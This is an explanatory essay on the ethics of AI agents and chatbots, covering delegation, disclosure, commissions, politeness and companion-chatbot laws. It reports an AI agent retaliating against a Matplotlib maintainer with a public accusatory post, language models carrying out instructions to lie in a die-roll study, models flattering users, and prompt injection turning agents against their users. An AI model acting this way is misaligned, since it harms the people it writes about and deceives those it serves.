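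These limits all depend on the agent working for its user. Hidden instructions in a web page, email or document can trick an agent into doing something else, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk without eliminating it. Simon Willison has warned since 2025 against letting an agent read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. An agent in charge of an inbox can do all three. Someone who wants help with shopping can avoid much of the danger by not connecting her email.

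### Asking for a result and getting a lie

The woman would rather not pay the $40, so she might add "and get them to waive the fee". Clinics often waive fees when a patient is ill. She wouldn't have told the agent to say that she is ill, and might be shocked if it did, but she would have given it a goal it could achieve by lying.

Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this kind of instruction in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). They used a die-roll task, a standard way to measure cheating. Participants see the result of a roll and report it, and higher reported numbers earn more money, so they can profit by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

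Other participants had a machine report for them and chose its instructions. Some wrote rules specifying which number to report for each roll, and about three quarters of them stayed honest. Some picked the machine's training data, and about half of them stayed honest. The last group only set a goal on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, and fewer than one in six asked for full accuracy.

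Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" is plainly instructing the machine to lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine will work out the details. Some participants may have read the dial as permission, since the researchers had offered profit as an ordinary option and the sums were small. But ordinary delegation is similar, because personal agents accept goals and their users seldom specify the means.

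Köbis and colleagues also had people write plain-language instructions for either a human or a language model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, depending on the task, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Explicitly banning the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions more than general reminders about honesty did, but usually didn't eliminate it.

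A human assistant who refuses to invent a fever to get a clinic's fee waived protects both the clinic and an employer who gave careless instructions. People who delegate to software lose some of that protection and have to supply it themselves. Someone who wants the fee waived could write, "Ask whether they will waive the fee, and give no reason except the true one." If they don't say how the agent should get the waiver because they would rather not know, they bear much of the blame for a lie they could easily have predicted.

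### What an agent owes the receptionist

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that spoke with natural hesitations as it phoned a hair salon to book an appointment. Critics objected that the person answering had no way to know she was talking to a machine, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

The critics were right that an agent phoning a clinic should say what it is. This follows from the standard suggested for drafted messages, because the receptionist has good reasons to want to know. She may need to ask whether the appointment is urgent, which the agent can't judge, and a company may be storing what she says. She may also not want to be as patient with a program that can keep asking for an earlier slot indefinitely as she would be with a flustered caller. The agent should also say whom it is acting for, so that the clinic knows whom to call if something goes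 wrong. Filling in an online form is different, at least where the clinic accepts agents, because there the clinic mainly needs the correct details.

Email makes this harder, since a message from the woman's own account appears to come from her. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). That would help if the address made clear that an AI was writing.

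An agent that discloses it is an AI may get worse service, and some businesses refuse agents altogether. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user.

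Perplexity has a point that banning agents can shut out people who can't easily use a phone or a website. A shop may also want human visitors mainly because they look at advertisements. These are reasons to press the shop to change its policy, or perhaps to force it to, but they don't entitle an agent to pretend to be a person.

Agents can burden other people even when they are honest. Most people wouldn't spend an afternoon calling fifteen clinics to find the earliest appointment, but an agent can make the calls without taking any of its user's time. If it holds a slot at each clinic while the user decides, fourteen other patients have to wait longer. A fair rule is that an agent shouldn't take more of other people's time than its user would be willing to ask for in person.

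### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up part of Matplotlib, a free library of code for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project wanted a human who understood each contribution and had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice against AI and of guarding his own status. It later posted an apology.

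The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up agents with few restrictions. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the agent as an experiment. The operator claimed to have supervised it very little and never told it to write about Shambaugh. But the agent's standing instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Nobody outside can confirm the operator's account, so the operator may have been more involved.

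Those who blame the operator can compare the agent to a dog. An owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose is responsible for a bite even if he didn't choose the victim. The operator here also wrote the instructions that made the agent aggressive, gave it a blog and didn't watch it. Being surprised by the post is no defence, because supervision is meant to prevent such surprises.

Those who blame developers answer that an owner can get to know a dog, while a user knows almost nothing about how a model will behave in a new situation. The developer trained and tested the model, and could have made it refuse to attack private individuals. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to deserve the blame for them.

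The Shambaugh case doesn't look like a gap in responsibility. Several people could each have prevented the harm, which is a reason to blame more of them, though not equally. It makes sense to divide responsibility by who could foresee a harm and who could stop it. By that test, the operator bears most of the responsibility here. If the woman had asked a Dot to chase a refund and it had published an insult to a shop assistant, OpenAI would bear most of the responsibility, because it chooses the model, runs the computer and checks the actions. She would bear more if she had told the Dot to do whatever it takes or had ignored an earlier warning.

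However the user and the company divide the blame, the victim shouldn't have to wait for them to do it. Shambaugh needed somebody to take down the post, and for days he didn't know who was behind it. A user can at least make herself reachable, stop the agent when someone complains, and put things right before she argues with the company over fault. The company's terms can settle that argument, but the victim never agreed to them.

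### Whom the agent serves when its maker earns from purchases

Meta doesn't charge for Muse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund the agent by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI charges a subscription for Dots and, for now, takes no cut of purchases.

A commission gives a company a reason to want its users to buy something, and to choose the more expensive option. At a 3% commission, the company would earn $12 on a $400 flight, $7.50 on a $250 train ticket, and nothing if the user stayed at home. In OpenAI's example of the television, an agent that notices the lower price and asks for a refund saves its user $300, but a company that earns its money from commissions has no financial reason to build that feature.

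Advisers who earn commissions can still give good advice. Travel agents relied on commissions for decades and often served their customers well, partly because a customer who felt cheated could go elsewhere. Commissions, like advertising, also spare users a subscription fee. But a traveller could look at the travel agent's brochures and ask a competitor, whereas a user who delegates a search to an AI agent sees only the results it returns. If the AI agent left out the cheapest hotel one time in ten, the user would be unlikely to notice.

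Subscriptions also create a conflict, though a less obvious one. OpenAI earns the same fee however much work a Dot does, and the work is expensive. Forlini reports that Dots now send different tasks to different models, some of which use much less computing power. That may be efficient, but the company also saves money whenever a search ends early, so the user may get less work than she thinks she is paying for. OpenAI has promised not to take a cut only "for now," and it expects to lose a great deal of money this year, so the promise may not last.

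A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee or a client's lawyer. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary" for its finance feature, which gives information and can't move money, and that users are responsible for their financial decisions. This is easier to accept for a program that explains a budget than for one that shops. A person who lets an agent search and pay for her no longer sees most of what she would need to look after her own interests, which is why people expect loyalty from a human agent. A company that asks for this much trust should at least show any commission next to the price and never let it affect the order of the results.

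Loyalty to the user also has limits, since it would not justify lying to the clinic for her. The agent has little room to steer her on this errand, because only one clinic has her appointment and no one earns a commission on the late fee. It would have more room if she asked it to find a counsellor. She would then do well to ask what the company earns from each name on the list, and to run the same search herself once to see who is missing.

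## Being polite or rude to a machine

A woman asks a chatbot about her marriage. When it misreads her question for the third time, she tells it that it is stupid and useless, and it apologizes and tries again. She would be ashamed to speak to a waiter like that, but a waiter would mind being insulted. If present chatbots feel nothing, as Earp and colleagues assume, her insult hurt nobody, and it is hard to say whom she could have wronged.

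*Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of children with smart speakers at home, cites research in which more than 40% of pupils' exchanges with a voice assistant were inappropriate, ranging from rudeness to sexual language. Adults worry that children who talk this way to a speaker will talk to people the same way.

### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant had a similar worry about animals. He thought people have no duties to animals, because animals are not rational, yet he condemned a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work. In Kant's view, the man damages his own humanity, though he does not wrong the dog, and someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Philosophers call the duty to treat the dog well an indirect duty, because it exists for the sake of other people.

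Kate Darling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended the argument to robots. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she considers whether the law should give robot companions limited protection, much as it protects animals from abuse. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. People who regularly treat lifelike robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly.
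2. People ought to avoid things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating lifelike robots badly.

Even if the argument works, its second step shows only that the woman had some reason to hold back, one that other reasons could outweigh. Heavy drinking and stressful jobs also make people more likely to treat others badly, but few people would ban either for that reason.

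The first step is a claim about psychology. Flattery argues that people's moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what they believe about it, in reply to the objection that people know the difference between a chatbot and a waiter. Darling had groups of people play with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, then told them to destroy the toys. Everyone refused, though they knew the dinosaurs felt nothing. In 2015 many people were upset by a video in which a Boston Dynamics employee kicked a robot dog to show how well it kept its balance. Flattery argues that repeatedly suppressing such reactions may weaken them, and that people need them in their dealings with one another.

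Those examples involve bodies that stagger or squirm. A chatbot has no body, and according to Flattery, a body probably makes a psychological difference. But unlike dogs and toy dinosaurs, a chatbot answers in sentences, so it may provoke some reactions more strongly and others less.

### Video games as a precedent

Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, doubts that mistreating robots makes people treat each other worse. People who abuse animals often abuse people too, but a violent temperament could explain both. She compares robots to video games, in which players tear out an opponent's organs knowing that nobody suffers. Politicians and newspapers blamed such games for school shootings, on evidence she considers hopelessly weak. In her view, a social robot is a machine with a fictional character laid over it. People may pity it, but the pity fades,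 as it does after a sad film.

Flattery answers that no ethics board would approve an experiment to test whether games make people commit assault, so the lack of proof is unsurprising. He also cites a 2020 review by the American Psychological Association that linked violent games to more aggression and less empathy, though other researchers found no such link. Sweeney cites studies in which teenagers who play these games have better mental health and closer families. These findings are also correlations, and she has just warned against inferring causes from correlations.

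Video games are a poorer precedent for rudeness than for violence. Sweeney points out that using a game controller does not teach anyone to fire a gun, and that a strong emotional barrier keeps most people from hurting others. Neither point applies much to insults. A woman who types an insult to a chatbot does exactly what she would do to insult her sister by text, and little stops a tired person from sending a curt message. So even if games have never made anyone violent, rudeness to chatbots could still carry over to people, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

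### What the experiments found

In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an animated character on a tablet told 22 children aged five to ten that saying "bungo" would make it speak faster. Later, each child's parent, and then a researcher the child had not met, deliberately spoke very slowly to the child. Fifteen of the children said "bungo" to their parent, mostly as a joke, but only four said it to the researcher.

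The University of Washington (2021) presented this as a sign that parents might not need to worry about bossy children. Sweeney goes further and cites it as evidence that such habits do not carry over into children's general conversations with people. That is a strange reading, since two thirds of the children used the word with a parent. The study does suggest that children adapt a habit to the person they are talking to. But "bungo" is not rude, the parents had watched the children learn it, and the visit took about 46 minutes. The researcher's turn also came last, when some children may have tired of the game. The study did not test whether a child who shouts at a speaker for years becomes ruder to people.

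The most direct test with adults is *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). In July 2025, American supervisors worked with GPT-4o on a public statement about a dangerous toy. While asking for improvements, some told the model it should feel proud of its work, some told it to feel ashamed, some expressed anger and some stayed neutral. All participants then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a product test. Raters who did not know how each participant had treated the model scored the emails from one to five. Participants who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 against 1.61).

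This is evidence that tone can carry over, but it doesn't show that being rude to AI makes people ruder than they would otherwise be. The researchers report differences only between blame and praise, so praising the model may have made people gentler while blaming it did nothing. They report no effect of anger, which is odd if hostility carries over. Participants were also following instructions, and wrote to Jamie minutes later about another faulty piece of work. No comparison group criticised something other than an AI, so writing a harsh product review might have had the same effect. With 151 emails and one short session, the experiment can't show that any effect lasts.

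Forcing people to be polite may not make them more polite. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) cites an experiment in which users had to wake a voice assistant with a polite word such as "Please" instead of "Hey", and behaved less politely as a result. Perhaps they felt they had already been polite enough.

The evidence for spillover is weak, but so is the evidence against it, since hardly anyone has looked for effects over months. A better study would randomly assign families to be curt or courteous to their assistants for half a year, and have teachers and colleagues who don't know the assignment rate the family members' manners.

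### Bad character without bad consequences

Robert Sparrow, the critic of robot pets, thinks people can judge cruelty to robots without waiting for such a study. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), he imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man speaks politely to the white one, but swears at the black one and beats it. Sparrow expects many people to call this racist and wrong, even though neither robot feels anything. He explains this with virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. Vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies, so someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot is already being cruel, whatever he does afterwards.

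The example is persuasive, but Sparrow's argument from it is weaker. It relies on intuitions, and his evidence that others share them is that audiences at his talks seemed to. He also concludes that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical, which would imply that many readers of crime novels are doing something wrong. It seems better to ask what a person enjoys about the representation. A reader of detective stories mostly enjoys the puzzle, whereas the man with the butlers seems to enjoy his contempt for black people.

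By that test, the woman deserves little blame. She was tired and took no pleasure in the insult, so it shows impatience, as slamming a drawer would. A man who spends his evenings making a companion chatbot beg for mercy is harder to excuse, though he might be writing a horror story with it.

### Whether courtesy encourages false beliefs

Sparrow doesn't give corresponding credit for kindness. An attempted murder is nearly as bad as a murder even if it was never likely to succeed, because it still expresses the wish to kill. But he thinks kindness also requires understanding what would do some good, and a man who gives treats to a robot dog does no good to anyone. In his earlier *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow argues more harshly that being sentimental about such machines violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. Flattery describes a more practical worry from the computer scientist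 Joanna Bryson, that treating robots like people diverts care and money from humans who need them.

These are good objections to neglecting one's family for a machine, which is a danger for some people attached to AI companions, but they are poor objections to "please", which most people type out of habit. Someone who swears at her car doesn't believe it can hear her. If people can refuse to smash a toy dinosaur without believing it feels pain, they can presumably thank a chatbot without believing it is pleased. Bernays and colleagues cite a 2025 report that "please" and "thank you" cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but with hundreds of millions of users, that comes to cents per person.

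Flattery concludes that if mistreating lifelike machines is risky, developers should avoid making machines seem to have feelings unless they have a good reason. Users would then feel less pity that they have to suppress and have less cause for misplaced kindness.

### Whether tone changes the answer

Some people are polite to chatbots, and others rude, because they expect better answers. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones. GPT-4o got 80.8% right when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude. The difference is two questions in 50, and polite prompts might have done better with a different set of questions.

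*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models. In 27 of 36 comparisons, a model was less accurate with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones, but usually only slightly. Gemini showed no statistically significant effect. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) compared 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages and concluded that the effects depend on the language and the model.

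*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o averaged between 88.5% and 88.7% on 570 questions whether the prompts were polite, very polite or sycophantic. Its score with the very polite prompts ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% over ten runs, so chance variation between runs affected the score more than the degree of politeness did.

Tone may matter more when a user asks for a second draft. Bernays and colleagues had raters judge, on a five-point scale, how much GPT-4o improved its toy statement. The statement improved most when users praised the model (3.70), but it also improved more when they were angry (3.53) than when they were neutral (2.84). Both praise and anger seem to have helped, so the result doesn't particularly support being polite. The researchers also tested whether tone changed the model's advice on a dilemma between public safety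 and the company's survival. The paper's abstract and results section conflict on the effects of anger and blame, so that finding is hard to use.

All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, and they aren't a good reason to be rude to a chatbot or to flatter it. When a chatbot misreads a question, telling it which part it misread will probably help more than rudeness or flattery, since neither identifies the mistake.

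### Letting Claude end a conversation

Anthropic is not certain that chatbots feel nothing, although the argument so far has assumed it. In August 2025, the company gave two models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). It described itself as "highly uncertain" about whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter morally for their own sake, so it was looking for ways to reduce the risk of harming them that take few resources, in case model welfare is possible.

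The feature is for extreme cases, and the woman's outburst would not come close to triggering it. Claude may end a chat only after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

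In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when users kept seeking harmful content, such as sexual material about children. This is weak evidence of feeling. A model that learned from human writing and was then trained to refuse such requests would probably produce distressed language whether or not it felt anything. But a precaution that barely inconveniences users doesn't need strong evidence. The same reasoning would not justify a precaution with serious consequences for them, such as cutting off a desperate person because he swears.

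In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) took a firmer view, calling machines tools, not persons. He quoted his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which says that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave "those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity" (English text reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

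The warning about responsibility doesn't depend on his view about feelings. Suppose a personal agent publishes a false accusation, and the law treats the agent as a person with its own liability. The victim could have a claim only against a program that owns nothing, while the company and the user who deployed it keep their money. That would be a bad arrangement even if the program could suffer.

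The Pope's concern is a much weaker objection to what Anthropic did. Ending a chat doesn't make Claude liable for anything, and Anthropic remains answerable for the feature and can withdraw it. The law already protects animals from cruelty without making them responsible for damage, and Darling's proposal followed that model. The Pope's concern does apply if a company starts to speak of what its model "chose" when the company should be explaining its own decisions.

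### Manners that don't depend on machine feelings

If chatbots turned out to feel, users would owe them some consideration directly, and nobody yet knows how much. Several conclusions hold either way.

Users should be civil whenever their words may reach a person. A shop's chatbot may transfer the conversation to an employee, who will read the earlier messages, and a personal agent may forward its user's wording to a receptionist. Adults should also avoid being rude to voice assistants in front of small children. The evidence that children copy such rudeness is limited, but avoiding it takes little effort. Enjoying cruelty is a bad sign in anyone, even when the only target is a program.

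Users may still be blunt. They can interrupt a chatbot, tell it that it is wrong, or close it without saying thank you or goodbye. Being polite to a machine should never keep anyone from complaining to the company that made it.

The woman doesn't owe the chatbot an apology, but she owes her son one if she notices that she is becoming as short with him as she is with the chatbot.

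## Rules set by legislatures and developers

A lonely 14-year-old may find it much harder than the woman does to close a companion app that begs the user to stay. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product, so Garcia could argue that its design was defective. Earp and colleagues point out that this classification matters because liability law treats products and services differently. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided who was to blame.

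Two California state senators introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. That April, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had often talked to ChatGPT about suicide, took his own life. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, the bill drew more attention after Raine's death and after reports that internal Meta documents showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

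### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a program can do, regardless of how the company markets it, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

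Since 1 January 2026, a company has had to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also publish and follow a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service if they mention either. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

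Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. No court seems to have ruled on such a claim yet. A claim over a missing reminder could be hard to win, because the person suing would have to show that the omission caused the injury.

The duties to minors are also easy to avoid because they apply only when the company knows the user's age. If the woman's son borrows her account, he gets no reminder, and the company has little reason to find out who is typing.

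The bill was originally broader. A May 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version that would have required reminders for users of all ages and stopped companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The ban on unpredictable rewards was the rule that dealt most directly with how an app holds people's attention. Both provisions were still in the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but neither is in the final law.

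### How Adam's Law changes it

A second law, named after Adam Raine, addresses that problem for children. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reprints the text. Companies will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections meant for children. By default, children will be limited to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, push notifications will be off, and the chatbot will not remember earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

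Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to a child that it has emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. SB 243 has no such rules.

Under California's law, when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, the company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it notifies nobody and the child then seriously self-harms because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable. This flexibility could protect a child who is in danger from a parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the rule more strictly, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a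 threat of self-harm.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but the new rules do not include the $1,000 minimum in SB 243.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its own rules do not start until 1 July. As written, the law seems to leave six months in which California requires no break reminders for anyone.

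Checking ages also reduces privacy. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For browser users, the state's proposed regulations would let companies analyse faces or check government identification. The woman might have to show her face before she could talk about her drinking, or accept a child's limits. The proposal also allows cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, which would be much better for her.

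### New York, China and the European Union

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and, like the early versions of SB 243, requires reminders for adults as well as children. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) cites the law as Article 47 of the state's General Business Law.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to look for signs that a user is becoming dependent and have a human take over when a user talks about suicide. Companies would also have to let users leave when asked, which would rule out the guilt-inducing farewells that researchers found in companion apps. But a company can detect dependence only by monitoring its users' emotions, and many people would object to that more than to a reminder.

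Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

| Rules | Who gets a notice | Reminders during use | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Anyone who could be misled, and known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | Injured users, by suing |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Children | Periodically, with default time limits | Prosecutors and injured children |
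| New York | All users of AI companions | Every three hours | The state attorney general |
| China's draft | All users | After two hours, or on signs of dependence | Government regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone to whom it is not obvious | None | National authorities |

### Whether it helps to know it is a machine

All five sets of rules are based on the assumption that people are safer if they know they are talking to a machine. This is plausible for a receptionist who answers the phone and hears a natural voice, but people who open a companion app usually know they are talking to a machine. When Setzer used Character.AI, it already displayed a warning above the chats that everything the characters said was made up.

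In the experiments on quarrels, advice labelled as coming from an AI swayed people as much as advice labelled as human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether an AI label changes political persuasion, in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

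People learned almost nothing new from the label. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and three in ten of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The researchers had also told every group that a campaign was behind the chat, so its general purpose was not hidden. The third group may have been reacting to the order to conceal that purpose, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that order from the effect of the rest of what they read.

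Requiring companion apps to disclose their aims might not be enough, since the banner warning people about flattery did not reliably change how right they felt about their own conflicts. Disclosure may do less for someone who has just quarrelled with her sister and badly wants to be right than for someone with little invested in a policy that a researcher assigned. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from 4TU. Ethics and Technology, similarly argues that attachment to chatbots often comes from what people desire, so teaching them how chatbots work will not protect them.

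Reminders could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, published in February 2026. They point out that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. A reminder might encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. Telling an isolated person that her only source of support is not human could also make her feel more alone. These worries are reasonable, but the paper does not test whether reminders hurt anyone.

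*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a trial of Replika, offers some support for reminders. People who saw the chatbot as more human also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. If reminders made people humanise chatbots less, they might also reduce these effects. But the researchers did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so a third factor, such as a wish for company, might explain both the humanising and the reported effects.

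In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) want chatbots to be designed to break that illusion. One example would be a companion that never claims to have missed its user. Adam's Law requires something similar for children by targeting claims of emotion. This seems more promising than a label because it changes the messages themselves, whereas a notice every three hours may be outweighed by everything the chatbot writes in between.

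### Whether break prompts work

Unlike an AI notice, a break prompt can help someone who knows she is talking to an AI but has lost track of time. No published trial seems to have tested break prompts on users of AI companions.

Three hours is probably a poor trigger for a reminder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their habits change, may be better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens a chatbot 30 times a day for five minutes each time spends two and a half hours on it without reaching a three-hour reminder. A child with this pattern would exceed the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law but not its one-hour session limit.

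Companies could easily run a trial by randomly assigning users to get a prompt or not. Researchers should measure how much time people spend with others over the following weeks, since users who end a session after a prompt may just start the next one sooner. They could also compare adult users in New York, where the law requires reminders, with those in California, where it doesn't. That comparison would fail if companies sent everyone the same reminders for convenience.

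### Two developers' documents

No law can specify how a chatbot should answer every question, so much depends on how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI describes this in its Model Spec, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announces a version organised around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means that models should help people pursue what they value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of those values.

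Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The first version, from 2023, was a list of short rules that drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). The January 2026 version, whose main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, is 79 pages long and relies more on the model's judgment. Under this version, it is acceptable for people to depend on Claude for some things, provided they would endorse that dependence on reflection.

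If the woman asks for a short program to sort ten years of family photos by date, the model should write it under both documents. Her instruction is clear, and she is unlikely to regret never having learned to program. The constitution uses a request for code as an example of reliance that is usually fine. If her son asked for the same program for his computing homework, the model would have some reason under either document to find out whether he was supposed to be learning, but it would only know to do so if he mentioned the homework.

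Suppose a man asks a chatbot every morning whether he may shower before breakfast, whether the blue shirt is all right, and whether he may ring his brother. If only his instructions mattered, the model would answer. OpenAI's value of human agency is a reason not to, because answering every day may make it harder for him to choose for himself. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for an exception but gives no criterion for making one. This case is difficult, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

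Anthropic's test suits him better because it is based on whether he would want to depend on the chatbot in this way. A man with a brain injury who struggles to put tasks in order might be glad of the help, as he would be of a checklist on the bathroom door. A man with severe anxiety might feel worse each time he asks and wish he could stop. The two men could send identical messages, and even asking them directly may not reveal the difference, since an anxious man who is about to ask for permission will probably say he wants to keep asking.

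I think the chatbot should answer him and add that he doesn't need its permission. After several mornings of this, it could mention the pattern and ask which of these decisions he would like to start making alone. Refusing to answer could leave him standing in the hallway. Giving him vague answers to wean him off asking would be worse, because he wouldn't know what was happening. Passages of Claude's constitution reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) criticise a similar practice, in which a model gives watered-down help without telling the user why.

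All this requires the chatbot to remember him, because a question about a shower seems harmless on its own. But the record of his habits needed to protect him from dependence also puts his privacy at risk. Under Adam's Law, memory is off by default for children, except for information needed to keep a child safe.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic found Claude flattering users in a quarter of conversations about relationships two to three months after the company published the constitution. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, so a developer that trains its models on user approval may undermine its own stated values.

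### Whether such rules treat adults like children

An adult who enjoys talking to an AI companion in the evening could reasonably resent a law that makes it interrupt her with reminders. Few users seem to be at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. If the estimate is right, a reminder meant for one such person would also go to about 666 others. But 0.15% of 1.2 billion weekly users is 1.8 million people.

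The numbers support rules that place very little burden on everyone else, such as a single notice that takes a moment to read. The time limits in Adam's Law would be much harder to justify for adults, but some adults may face them anyway if a company treats all its users as children. The housebound man who talks to an AI companion for two hours before ringing his daughter would lose half his conversation, unless the company knew he was an adult and changed the setting.

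Many of the proposed rules restrict only the company. It is odd to call a law paternalistic when it stops an app from making a user feel guilty for leaving, because the law takes away nothing she wants and makes it easier for her to do what she has already decided.

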